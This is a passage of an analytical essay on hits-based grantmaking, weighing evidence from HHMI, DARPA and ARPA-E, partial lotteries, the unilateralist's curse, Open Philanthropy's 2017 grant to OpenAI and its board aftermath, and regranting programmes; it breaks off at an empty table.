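Some funders choose people and let them decide what to work on. The best-known example is the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American philanthropy that tolerates early failure and lets the biomedical scientists it supports change direction. By contrast, a grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually pays for a project whose aims the scientist has set out in advance.

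Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, used this difference to study how incentives affect scientific exploration. They compared the careers of HHMI investigators with those of similarly qualified scientists who had NIH grants, and found that the HHMI investigators published more high-impact papers. This is some of the best evidence that patient funding can produce more hits, because it compares two groups of scientists rather than starting from a list of famous discoveries.

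Selection may explain part of the difference. HHMI tries to choose people who are about to do outstanding work, and its judges may notice promise in an interview that does not show up in a publication record. Matching the groups on past prizes and well-cited papers reduces this problem but can't remove it. The appointment also brings prestige, which may attract better students and more citations for the same work.

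The HHMI study supports Karnofsky's preference for funding strong leaders with few conditions better than it supports his willingness to back ideas with thin evidence. HHMI funds scientists who already have strong records and gives them time to take their own risks. Even if this approach caused the whole difference, that would not show that a funder should accept a 90% chance of failure on each project.

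### The DARPA model

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) keeps much more control over the research it pays for. The Department of Defense set it up in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, to prevent further technological surprises. By 2018 it had a budget of about $3 billion a year and roughly 100 programme managers. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) describes how it works.

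DARPA hires scientists and engineers from universities, companies and other parts of government to manage programmes for three to five years. Each manager talks to researchers and military users, looks for a neglected problem, and designs a programme with a specific technical goal. The manager then chooses the research teams, and sometimes assembles them, without having to consult outside reviewers. The teams report every quarter, and if a project goes badly, the manager can change its goals, cut its budget or end it.

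A manager employed for a short term has little reason to build up a record of safe choices. Short terms also weaken accountability, because the manager has usually moved to another job by the time anyone knows whether a programme has worked. Azoulay and colleagues point out that giving staff this much freedom makes the agency's results depend heavily on the talent of a few individuals.

DARPA's supporters usually cite the internet and GPS, which grew out of research the agency supported in the 1950s and 1960s. Either could have made up for a very large number of failures. But these are case histories, like Karnofsky's examples from philanthropy, and they don't show how much the agency spent on projects that led nowhere or what would have happened without it. Outside researchers have had little chance to find out. Azoulay and colleagues knew of only two academics who had ever gained access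 to DARPA's internal archives, and those two wrote a history of a single programme, the agency's effort to build machine intelligence.

DARPA has also not followed a single model that could explain its success. In the 1960s, and again in the 1990s, the agency mostly announced broad areas of interest and funded people it thought were promising. George Heilmeier, its director in the 1970s, and Tony Tether, its director in the 2000s, put much more emphasis on milestones and on deciding at each one whether to continue a project. The research that led to the internet dates from the looser period in the 1960s, so it is weak evidence for strict milestones.

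### ARPA-E overrules its reviewers

Congress funded ARPA-E in 2009 to copy DARPA's approach in energy technology. Because clean energy attracts more political scrutiny than defence, ARPA-E asks outside experts to review every full proposal, but it lets programme directors ignore their scores. Goldstein and Kearney compared the proposals the directors chose with those ranked highest by peer review. They examined 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which the agency selected 31%.

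If each programme had funded the same number of proposals but chosen them strictly by reviewers' scores, 55% of the 165 completed projects would not have been funded. If the directors had ignored the scores, the figure would have been close to 69%, the overall rejection rate. The directors therefore agreed with the reviewers somewhat more often than chance would predict, but overruled them on about half of the projects.

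The directors seem to have favoured proposals that at least one reviewer rated highly. Among proposals to the same programme with the same lowest score, each extra point on the highest score raised the chance of selection by 16 percentage points. An extra point on the lowest score made hardly any difference. This makes sense if a few successes produce most of the value. A reviewer who thinks a proposal could be worth a thousand ordinary ones can give it no more than a 5, and middling scores from two colleagues can easily pull the average below the cutoff.

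But a champion may be wrong. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of giving a mediocre proposal top marks, the chance that at least one does so is 27% with three reviewers and 52% with seven. A funder that looks only for champions will therefore find more false ones as it adds reviewers. ARPA-E's directors had some protection against this because they were technical experts who read the comments and sometimes knew which reviewers to discount.

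They also favoured proposals that reviewers called "creative" over others in the same programme with the same average score. But only 2% of reviews used the word, and Goldstein and Kearney tested fifteen words, so this result could partly be luck.

### Whether the overruled projects did worse

The projects that the directors funded despite low average scores produced about as much in the short term as the ones reviewers had scored highly. The table gives the differences, adjusted for programme, organisation type and award size. The ranges are rough 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

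| Outcome by the end of 2015 or early 2016 | All projects | Difference for low-scoring projects | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −6 points | −20 to +9 |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +3 points | −20 to +25 |
| Private funding, a new company or other market activity | 32% | +3 points | −14 to +20 |

With only 165 projects, the study could have missed a fairly large difference in either direction. One of its fifteen comparisons did support the reviewers' judgement. Projects whose lowest score fell below the line were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application, but with that many comparisons, the difference may be due to chance.

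Nobody knows what the high-scoring proposals the directors rejected would have achieved, which is a more serious gap. The directors chose both of the groups being compared, and they presumably rescued only the low-scoring proposals they had good reason to believe in. The results suggest that a knowledgeable person can overrule a panel without obviously worse short-term outcomes, but they don't show that the directors' portfolio was better than the panel's would have been.

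ARPA-E also manages its projects closely, which may have helped the weaker ones. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, found that ARPA-E staff often changed projects' budgets and especially their timelines, and reacted more strongly to poor performance than to good performance. Projects that staff had cut back were less likely to produce short-term results than projects that ended up a similar size without cuts. This suggests staff could recognise trouble early, although the cuts themselves could have reduced what those projects produced.

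### Patents without a business advantage

*Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) compared the agency's first 25 start-ups, funded in 2010, with other young American clean-technology companies. The ARPA-E companies filed patents at about twice the rate of firms similar in age, technology, earlier patents and earlier investment. Companies that the agency had encouraged to apply and then rejected had no such advantage, and neither did those that another Energy Department office funded.

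ARPA-E's money and advice may have caused the extra patents, or its directors may have been good at spotting inventive companies. The agency celebrates patents and may also have pushed its companies to file more of them, which would raise the count without improving the technology.

The companies did better than the rejected applicants at raising venture capital, surviving, and going public or finding a buyer. But they did not do measurably better than similar clean-technology companies. This result is very uncertain because there were so few companies. The estimate for later venture funding is compatible with anything from 30% less than similar firms to five times as much. ARPA-E objected that the study left out start-ups that grew from university research the agency had sponsored, according to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone*.

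None of these measures can detect the technological transformation that ARPA-E was supposed to bring about. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) found signs of progress, including 36 new companies and more than $1.25 billion in private follow-on funding for 45 projects, but its committee did not expect the agency to have transformed anything after six years. For comparison, the committee looked at magnetic tape and magnetic disks, which each took more than 40 years to offer more storage per dollar than print and hardly improved for long periods. An evaluator who checked on either during one of those periods could reasonably have called it a failure. DARPA's director at the time, Arati Prabhakar, told the committee that there were "no viable metrics for judging success" at an agency of this kind.

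### Drawing lots

If reviewers can recognise weak proposals but can't rank the good ones, a funder could use them only to screen out the weak ones. In a partial lottery, a panel removes the proposals it considers unfit, and the funder draws at random among the rest. The microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang argued for lotteries in medical research funding in a 2014 newspaper article. Public funders in New Zealand, Switzerland and the UK have since tried partial lotteries, as have the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany and the Villum Foundation in Denmark.

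People support lotteries for several reasons, and evidence for one need not support the others. One reason is to reduce the cost of peer review. A 2009 paper on Canada's main science funder, which Goldstein and Kearney cite, argued that its peer review cost more than giving every qualified researcher a small grant would have. A lottery saves little of this if applicants still write full proposals and reviewers still read them, but it can shorten the arguments over which good proposal is best. Another reason is fairness, because a draw can't favour a famous university or a friend of the panel, although the panel can still do so when it decides who enters the draw. Researchers who expect a panel to overlook them may also be more willing to apply. A funder can check all of this within a few rounds by counting the hours spent writing and reviewing proposals, and by comparing the applicants and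 winners with those of earlier years.

It would take far longer to find out whether lotteries produce more breakthroughs. Suppose 1% of a panel's top-ranked grants become hits, compared with 2% of grants chosen by lottery. A funder would need about 2,300 grants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and would then have to wait until it could recognise the hits. A trial with a few hundred grants is too small to answer the question, even if it provides good evidence about cost and diversity.

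A lottery also discards whatever the reviewers do know, which can be a large loss when impact is heavy-tailed. Suppose a funder can afford half of the proposals that pass the first screening, and their impact is lognormal with σ = 2. A random draw will capture 50% of the total impact on average. If scores have a correlation of only 0.1 with the logarithm of impact, funding the top-scoring half captures 58%, which is 16% more impact for the same money. At a correlation of 0.3, it captures 73%. A lottery does better only if the correlation is negative, which a strong bias against novelty could cause but noise alone would not. At a correlation of −0.1, the top-scoring half captures 42%.

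### What carries over to a young field

AI safety in 2016 lacked some of what makes these methods work. HHMI can judge a biologist by their record and by how other biologists regard it. In AI safety, few people had long records, and there was less agreement about whose work mattered. A funder that copied HHMI's patience without its choice of proven scientists could spend years funding people who were never going to succeed.

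Azoulay and colleagues argue that the DARPA model suits new technologies that have a lot of room to improve and that private companies neglect, which describes early AI safety research quite well. They also think a programme needs goals that staff can measure. ARPA-E could ask for batteries that store electricity for $100 per kilowatt-hour, and everyone could see how far a team had to go. They consider an NIH initiative to revolutionise the understanding of the human brain a poor fit, because nobody can measure how well scientists understand it. The goal of making advanced AI safe has the same problem. A funder can set measurable targets for parts of the work, such as detecting a particular kind of failure in existing models, but a team could meet every target without making future systems any safer.

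Karnofsky's approach resembles DARPA's in letting one or a few knowledgeable people choose the grants, and HHMI's in attaching few conditions afterwards. Azoulay and colleagues suspect that such a mixture works less well, because the freedom to choose risky projects and the power to end them may depend on each other. They had no data to test this, and they note that the Gates Foundation also solicits work on a particular mission and then leaves researchers free to explore. Still, a grantmaker who backs a doubtful project and then leaves it alone for three years gives up ARPA-E's main way of limiting losses.

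The easiest practice to copy is probably ARPA-E's habit of collecting independent reviews and letting one person overrule them. The reviews cost little compared with the grants, and they don't force a funder to accept a compromise. They also leave a record of which grants the reviewers would have made and which ones the grantmaker chose against their advice. Some of the projects a funder turned down would go ahead with other people's money, so a funder that also tracked those projects could find out whether the grantmaker was right to overrule the reviewers, which ARPA-E's data could not show.

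## Grants that can do harm, and the 2017 grant to OpenAI

The fourth premise of hits-based giving is that when a grant fails, the funder generally loses little more than the money. For example, when an ARPA-E programme director overruled the reviewers and turned out to be wrong, the agency lost little beyond the project's budget. Some AI safety grants are different because they have a negative tail, a small chance of doing great harm.

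### Bets that can end below zero

A grant with a probability p of doing an amount of good G, and a probability q of doing an amount of harm H, has an expected value of

pG − qH

A grant with a chance p of doing good G and a chance q of doing harm H does more good than harm on average only if q is less than pG/H. For Karnofsky's long shot, which has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, pG is 500. If the possible harm is as large as the hit, the grant is better than nothing when the chance of harm is below 10%. If the harm is a hundred times as large, the limit is 0.1%. Matching the safe grant is harder. If the long shot also had a 0.5% chance of causing 50,000 deaths, it would have to prevent 7,500 deaths when it succeeded, instead of 5,000.

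Hits-based funders often see a wide spread of outcomes as a good sign. It can be one for a venture investor, who can lose only the money invested. Suppose a project's effect on the world follows a bell curve with an average of −1, so that it does harm on average. The table shows how the project looks to a funder who treats every harmful outcome as a mere failure.

| Standard deviation of the outcome | Average if harm counts as zero | Average if harm counts in full |
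|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.76 | −1 |
| 10 | 3.51 | −1 |

The true average never changes, but the more erratic the project is, the better it looks to someone who leaves out the harm.

Making many grants doesn't solve the problem. A hundred independent long shots will almost certainly include a hit, but if each also has a 0.5% chance of causing 50,000 deaths, there is a 39% chance that at least one of them will. Risk-averse funders have even more reason to avoid such grants. The expected value of one is still 250 deaths prevented, but Buchak's formula with r(p) = p² puts it at about −449, mostly because the formula weights the disaster at nearly twice its probability.

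The probability of disaster is also very hard to estimate. If the long shot has a 0.1% chance of causing 50,000 deaths, it prevents a net 450 deaths on average, but if the chance is 2%, it causes a net 500. A funder may not be able to tell from its own record which estimate is right, because even at 2%, there is a 36% chance that fifty such grants will pass without a disaster.

### Routes to harm

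A grant can speed up the development of powerful AI by paying for a lab's computing or making the lab more attractive to talented people. Safety research can have the same effect, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. In *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, the podcast host Patel asked about grants that backfire. Karnofsky agreed that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. If each extra year of preparation lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, bringing dangerous AI forward by a week would raise that chance by about 0.02 points.

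Political work can provoke opposition, as Karnofsky feared in 2016. A clumsy lobbying campaign could lead legislators to associate AI safety with one party or one company. Every other group in the field would then find it harder to get legislators to listen, but the funder's accounts would show only the cost of the campaign.

A weak project can also crowd out better work. If a funder gives a mediocre institute enough money to hire many of the researchers in a small field, nobody else can hire them. Other donors may assume the problem is taken care of, or copy a large funder's choice without examining it. This harm is probably more common than the others, though less dramatic.

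Some research spreads dangerous information. A study showing how to remove a model's safeguards warns the developers but also shows everyone else how to do it, and nobody can take it back after publication. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives an example from the late 1970s, when probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked and all kept it secret. The staff of a magazine, *The Progressive*, thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it.

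### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom and colleagues call the general problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several actors can take a step alone, the actor with the most optimistic estimate decides whether it happens, so harmful steps are taken too often. Bostrom and colleagues give a clearer example of failure from 1859, when a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits from England and released them in Australia. Many people could have done this before him, but it took only one who thought that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

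Nobody in this argument has to be selfish or biased. Suppose five funders consider a project whose true value is −1. Each forms an estimate equal to the true value plus an independent error, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each will fund the project if the estimate is above zero. A single funder makes this mistake only if the error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that all five avoid it is 0.84^5, or 42%, so at least one of them backs the project 58% of the time. In general, if each of N funders has a probability p of making the mistake,

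P(at least one funds it) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With ten funders the probability is 82%, and with twenty it is 97%. Buyers at auctions face a similar problem, called the winner's curse, because the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

In AI safety, this matters more for small grants than for large ones. Few funders can pay for a $30 million project, but someone who needs $20,000 can ask the Long-Term Future Fund and then one Manifund regrantor after another. With regranting, an unusual idea needs only one person to see its merit, so a harmful idea can also be funded if one person misses the danger.

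The figures above assume that the funders' errors are independent. Grantmakers who read the same essays and consult the same advisers will make many of the same mistakes, so twenty of them may make only three or four independent judgments. This weakens the curse, but they can all miss an error they share.

### The remedies and their costs

One remedy is for funders to compare estimates before anyone acts. Suppose the true values of projects follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A funder who estimates that a project is worth +1 should then expect a true value of about +0.5, because high estimates are partly luck. If she learns that four other, equally reliable funders each estimated −0.5, the best guess falls to −0.17, and she should decline. But talking takes time, and the funders may not know who else is considering the project. If the project involves dangerous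 information, describing it to more people may itself do the damage. People also still disagree after hearing all the arguments.

A funder can instead correct for the curse on its own, by asking what the project would be worth if everyone else who could fund it had judged it less favourably. In practice, the funder requires a higher estimate before acting. With the same assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best threshold is 0.54 for two funders and 1 for four. If four funders all use a threshold of 1, a project worth −1 goes ahead about 9% of the time instead of 50%, but a project worth +0.5 goes ahead only 77% of the time instead of 99%. The method also requires funders to guess how many others there are and how accurate everyone's estimates are. If only one of the four raises the threshold, the harmful project still gets funded 42% of the time.

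The third remedy is to let somebody else decide while keeping one's own opinion, which Bostrom and colleagues call "comply in action, defy in thought." Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards action, although it wouldn't protect against that person's mistakes. Laws and professional customs are more acceptable, but they may be biased themselves, and a national law can't restrain other countries. Researchers can also agree on a new procedure. In 1974, American microbiologists stopped work on recombinant DNA until a conference the following year agreed on safety guidelines.

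A majority vote requires deciding who can vote. If only those able to carry out a project vote on it, the result favours people who liked the idea enough to acquire the means to carry it out. A vote among AI safety grantmakers has the same bias, since few people become AI safety grantmakers unless they already think such grants do good.

Giving every funder a veto reverses the curse, because the most pessimistic estimate then decides. The table compares four rules for the five funders. The last column describes an unpopular hit, a project worth +1 that four of the five funders tend to undervalue by 2, so their estimates centre on −1.

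| Rule | Project worth −1 goes ahead | Project worth +1 goes ahead | Unpopular hit goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one funder can act | 58% | over 99.9% | 92% |
| One funder, chosen at random, decides | 16% | 84% | 30% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% | 10% |
| Any one funder can veto | under 0.1% | 42% | under 0.1% |

Majority voting works very well when errors are independent, but it rejects nine in ten of the unpopular hits that Karnofsky hoped to find. A veto blocks nearly all of them, along with more than half of the ordinary good projects. A funder could reasonably act alone when failure would cost only money, and seek wider agreement when a project could do serious or irreversible harm.

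### Whether acting alone usually turns out badly

Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their advice might not have made history go better. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most of the people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, adds the examples of Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and others, and argues that people already face so much pressure to conform that another rule against dissent would slow progress.

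These examples have the same weakness as Karnofsky's historical successes, because people remember the lone dissenters who were right. Bostrom and colleagues also point out that the curse could have done good overall in societies that were far too deferential and still be a problem in ones that reward originality. A commenter on the forum post observed that the model assumes actors share goals. Ellsberg's colleagues had been involved in the policies that the papers exposed, so they were not neutral judges of the common good.

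Later safeguards often catch a mistaken first step. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) describes a researcher whose computer screening finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. She should pass it on, because many later stages of drug development are designed to detect such dangers. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated activities and new technologies, and that future AI falls into all three groups. By this reasoning, a grant for an early experiment needs less caution than one that pays for founding a lab or publishing a dangerous method, since other people can still examine the experiment before anyone uses its results.

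### The $30 million grant

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced a grant that risked doing serious harm. OpenAI, which Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others had founded in December 2015, was then a nonprofit that worked mostly on advancing AI. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended giving it $10 million a year for three years as general support, which OpenAI could spend as it saw fit. Karnofsky would join the board of directors, and he and one other member would oversee the lab's work on safety and governance.

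Open Philanthropy expected to achieve more through this partnership than through the research it funded. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and encourage alignment research (making AI systems do what people intend) and serious analysis of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy also hoped to learn more about AI, meet leading researchers and make safety work more respectable. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two leading organisations outside universities and government that were openly trying to build transformative AI.

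Open Philanthropy explained the size of the grant as hits-based giving, a large investment in "a relatively small chance of very large impact". It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also thought planning ten years ahead was nearly impossible, so it preferred a close relationship with a leading lab to a bet on one line of research. Keeping the board seat was therefore important, because it was valuable mainly as a chance to act later.

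OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing the partnership. It then talked to OpenAI's leaders, other AI labs, safety organisations and its own technical advisers. Two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were researchers at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this in its announcement. It also wrote that its view of which labs mattered most relied heavily on its technical advisers. Comparing estimates with others protects against the unilateralist's curse only when the estimates are reasonably independent, and these two advisers had already chosen to work at OpenAI.

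In the announcement, Open Philanthropy did not weigh the possibility that the money would speed up AI development, although Karnofsky had advised funders the year before to estimate the worst plausible outcome. It did discuss one danger in OpenAI's strategy. At its launch, OpenAI had emphasised distributing AI widely, which could be harmful if some breakthroughs had to stay secret. By 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement with OpenAI on this, but said it would not be surprised if some arose later.

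OpenAI's founding is a better example of the unilateralist's curse than the grant, since few other funders could have offered $30 million for a board seat. According to *A Billion-Dollar Myth*, an article on Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk testified that he had wanted a counterweight to Google's dominance in AI. Former OpenAI staff later started Anthropic, and Musk started xAI. If each group sincerely believed that AI would be safer with its own lab in the race, the people most optimistic about adding a lab determined how many there would be.

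### What happened to the seat

In 2017, the year of the grant, OpenAI's founders were discussing other corporate structures. *A Billion-Dollar Myth* lists a for-profit subsidiary, a merger with Tesla and a cryptocurrency offering among the ideas. None of the questions Open Philanthropy planned to ask about the grant concerned whether OpenAI would remain a nonprofit.

Geo News' *OpenAI chief Altman says Elon Musk wanted control of ChatGPT maker* (2026) recounts that OpenAI created a for-profit entity in March 2019. The entity limited investors' returns, and Microsoft invested $1 billion, 33 times as much as Open Philanthropy had given. The nonprofit's board still formally controlled the company, but in practice OpenAI now needed investors who could provide far more money than any donor.

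Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined the board that year. Open Philanthropy no longer had its own representative on the board, but Toner could still raise its concerns.

In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, later testified that he had spent about a year collecting evidence for the directors. Most of the staff threatened to leave. Altman returned within days, and Toner and most of the other directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. In 2026 Mira Murati, the former chief technology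 officer, testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. Her testimony supports the directors' complaint, but she gave it more than two years after Altman's return.

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed another restructuring, which would have left the nonprofit with little power. The attorneys general of California and Delaware objected, and in 2025 they accepted a recapitalisation that gave the nonprofit 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can also block the release of a model. But the nonprofit gave up its exclusive claim to control any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that OpenAI built, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Musk sued over the shift to a for-profit business, and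 a jury rejected his case in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The remaining safeguards owe more to the two state governments than to the board seat that came with the 2017 grant.

### Whether the grant raised or lowered the risk

At the rate of Karnofsky's safe grant, $30 million would prevent 15,000 deaths. The OpenAI grant could match that by lowering the chance that everyone on Earth dies by about one in 530,000. The grant looks like very good value because the reduction needed is so small, but an equally small increase in risk would cancel the benefit. If a year of preparation is worth one percentage point of risk, as supposed earlier, bringing dangerous AI forward by less than two hours would be enough. The grant's cost therefore matters far less than whether it made a catastrophe more or less likely.

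Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued within weeks of the grant that Open Philanthropy had mainly lent OpenAI its reputation. The $30 million grant was only 3% of the $1 billion in pledges that OpenAI's founders had announced, so he concluded that what OpenAI really wanted was an endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He feared that a newcomer deciding where to give would see it and assume that people who worried about AI approved of OpenAI.

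Commenters replied that OpenAI already had famous founders and plenty of applicants, and that money pledged is not the same as money received. Hoffman answered that if the grant was large enough to matter, it had expanded an organisation that he thought was making AI more dangerous, and if it wasn't, Open Philanthropy was giving OpenAI its endorsement in exchange for the seat. Either would be a drawback, but this argument doesn't show that the drawback outweighed the value of the seat.

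The grant was substantial. Musk, who had promised much of the $1 billion, gave only about $38 million, according to KIOS's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so $10 million from the grant would have covered nearly a third of that year's costs. This weakens the claim that OpenAI wanted only an endorsement and strengthens the worry that the grant sped up its research.

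Defenders say that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere. It had wealthy backers and well-known researchers, and without the grant it would probably have raised its next round sooner, perhaps creating its for-profit arm before 2019. Critics respond that AI research is unpredictable, and that with less money OpenAI would have run fewer experiments and might have missed the result that impressed later investors. The defenders' account seems more likely, given how easily AI companies raised money in the following years. But if OpenAI could easily replace the grant, Open Philanthropy had little leverage as a donor, and Karnofsky had to rely on his board vote and persuasion.

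The endorsement may have mattered more than the money, because it encouraged people who worried about AI to work at OpenAI. Some of them did safety research, but others helped to build more powerful models. One defender of the grant guessed that people motivated by such worries had brought advanced AI forward by between six months and three years, and that the money itself had a tiny effect. Most of these people would probably have gone to OpenAI without the grant. But if the grant caused even one thousandth of a six-month speed-up, it brought advanced AI forward by more than four hours. That would be enough to outweigh the tiny reduction in risk needed to make the grant good value for money.

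Other critics think the seat was wasted. The safety-minded directors had the legal power to remove Altman as chief executive, and when they used it, they lost their positions. Defenders answer that nobody could have known this in advance. For a few days in November 2023, it seemed quite possible that Altman would not return, and if he hadn't, many of the same critics would presumably have called the grant a success. But it was foreseeable in 2017 that a lab with valuable technology would attract investors whose interests conflicted with the board's, and Open Philanthropy's announcement included no plan for that.

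Karnofsky defended the grant when Patel asked about it before the board crisis. He said Open Philanthropy tries to understand possible harms before a large decision and is somewhat conservative about them, but does not try to avoid harm at all costs. He did not accept that OpenAI had been bad for the world, though he called the question "highly debatable". He thought OpenAI had set some useful precedents and cared more about the dangers of AI than the company that would probably have taken its place. He also judged the grant separately from OpenAI's record, because the grant had given Open Philanthropy a part in the lab's early decisions. The published transcript garbles his overall verdict, so it is unclear whether he ranked the grant among Open Philanthropy's better ones.

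He gave no example of a decision at OpenAI that had gone differently because he was on the board. Supporters of the grant have said that the seat led to improvements they cannot describe for reasons of confidentiality, but outsiders cannot check this claim.

Open Philanthropy had planned an informal review each year and a more thorough one after three years. In the later review, it would assess whether OpenAI was a significant positive force for reducing the risk, and whether its own involvement was helping OpenAI become one. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published any of these reviews, and it apparently made no further grants to OpenAI. This does not necessarily mean it was disappointed, because by 2020 OpenAI had funding from Microsoft and much less need for donations.

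## Why foundations avoid risk and what lets some accept it

The fifth premise of hits-based giving is that philanthropists are better placed than governments or companies to back long shots. Officials who spend public money on nine failures in a row may have to answer to voters, and a company with the same record may go out of business. A foundation with an endowment doesn't depend on voters or customers. McCormick had the same freedom when she paid for research on the contraceptive pill.

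The same independence that lets a foundation take risks also protects it when it avoids them, so independence alone doesn't give its staff a reason to take any. A company that never tries anything new will probably lose customers to one that does, but a foundation can make safe, mediocre grants for fifty years without losing anything, and its grantees have every reason not to complain. Venture capitalists answer to their investors, yet they accept losing money on about half of their investments because they share in the profits when one succeeds.

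### Why staff and boards play safe

At most large foundations, programme officers look for projects and recommend them to a board. The board knows who recommended a grant that failed, but it usually never finds out when an officer turned down a project that would have been a hit. An officer who backs ten good long shots may have no successes, and the board can't easily tell that officer from an incompetent one. Recommending well-known institutions is therefore safer for an officer's career. DARPA weakens the incentive to play safe by hiring its programme managers for only a few years.

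Boards can be too cautious even if they never blame anyone. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argued that people tend to judge each risky decision in isolation, although they will face many more like it, a habit psychologists call narrow framing. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 10% chance of doing $15 million worth of good, and a board weighs losses 2.5 times as heavily as gains. The grant's expected net gain is $500,000, but the board will experience it as a loss of $850,000 and reject it. A board that votes on one proposal at a time could therefore reject forty such grants that it would approve as a group, because if their results were independent, it would see the group as a gain of about $14.5 million.

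Kahneman and Lovallo also argued that people are too optimistic about their own projects, which partly offsets their caution. If a foundation's board stopped judging each grant in isolation but still relied on optimistic forecasts, it might fund too many bad long shots.

Committees also discourage risk, because a proposal that nobody strongly dislikes can beat one that a single member loves. Manifund claims that letting regrantors decide alone avoids this problem and encourages more speculative grants, but it runs such a programme and gives no data. Panels may be less cautious when they know the funder wants long shots, as ARPA-E's seem to have been.

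Tax rules and paperwork make small, unusual grants expensive. American private foundations must get the tax authority to approve their procedures before they can pay individuals to study, and they must more closely monitor grants to organisations that are not public charities. The cost of investigating a grant also depends little on its size. If a grantmaker's time costs $4,000 a week, a week's investigation adds 0.4% to the cost of a $1 million grant but 20% to the cost of a $20,000 grant. Funders also worry about their reputations. One of Manifund's regrantors works at Longview, another grantmaker, and Manifund says he can use his regranting budget for projects that Longview may not want to endorse publicly.

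Most of this is reasoning from incentives. It explains why foundations might be cautious, but it can't show how many good long shots they turn down, because rejected proposals rarely leave a public record.

### What bolder arrangements give up

Some funders reduce the number of people who have to be comfortable with a strange grant. The simplest way is for the person who made the money to decide how to give it away. Trustees of a dead founder's fortune may feel obliged to preserve it, whereas Moskovitz and Tuna are free to lose their own. They also want to spend it within their lifetimes, and Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Good Ventures was approaching the rate of giving this requires. The drawback is that the funding depends on one couple's wealth and interests.

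Karnofsky prefers to have few decision-makers, which avoids compromise but leaves fewer colleagues to notice a mistake. Unrestricted support over several years lets grantees drop an idea that isn't working and try another, but it also means the funder can't stop funding after the first stage, as venture investors do to limit their losses.

Small, fast grants reach people before they accept another job, and the funder loses little money if one fails. The funder has less time to investigate, but this is often a sensible tradeoff when an investigation would cost a fifth as much as the grant. A project with a small budget can still do a lot of harm, however, since publishing a dangerous method may cost almost nothing.

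### How regranting works

Manifund credits the FTX Future Fund with pioneering regranting. The fund was part of the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and most of its money came from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. It opened in February 2022 and aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, as Howcroft (2023) reported in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*.

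*The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) describes how the FTX Future Fund began with 21 regrantors and offered each a budget, typically between $250,000 and a few million dollars, that would expire after six months. Regrantors developed their own grant ideas, preferably for new projects that large funders would miss, and dealt directly with grantees. They sent each recommendation to the fund's staff, who checked it mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and compliance with charity rules. Staff approved recommendations by default and usually decided within 72 hours, and the fund then paid the grantee. The fund also paid regrantors based on the amount and quality of their grants, with part of that pay depending on whether it later supported the same projects itself.

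Under this arrangement, one enthusiast can approve a project that might achieve nothing, but the staff can still veto one that might do damage. This offers some protection against the unilateralist's curse, provided the staff can recognise a dangerous project in three days. The pay rule has the same weakness as an impact market, because it rewards regrantors for guessing what the fund will like.

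*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) compared regranting with the fund's other ways of giving. The fund had more than 100 regrantors by then.

| Method | Grants and investments | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
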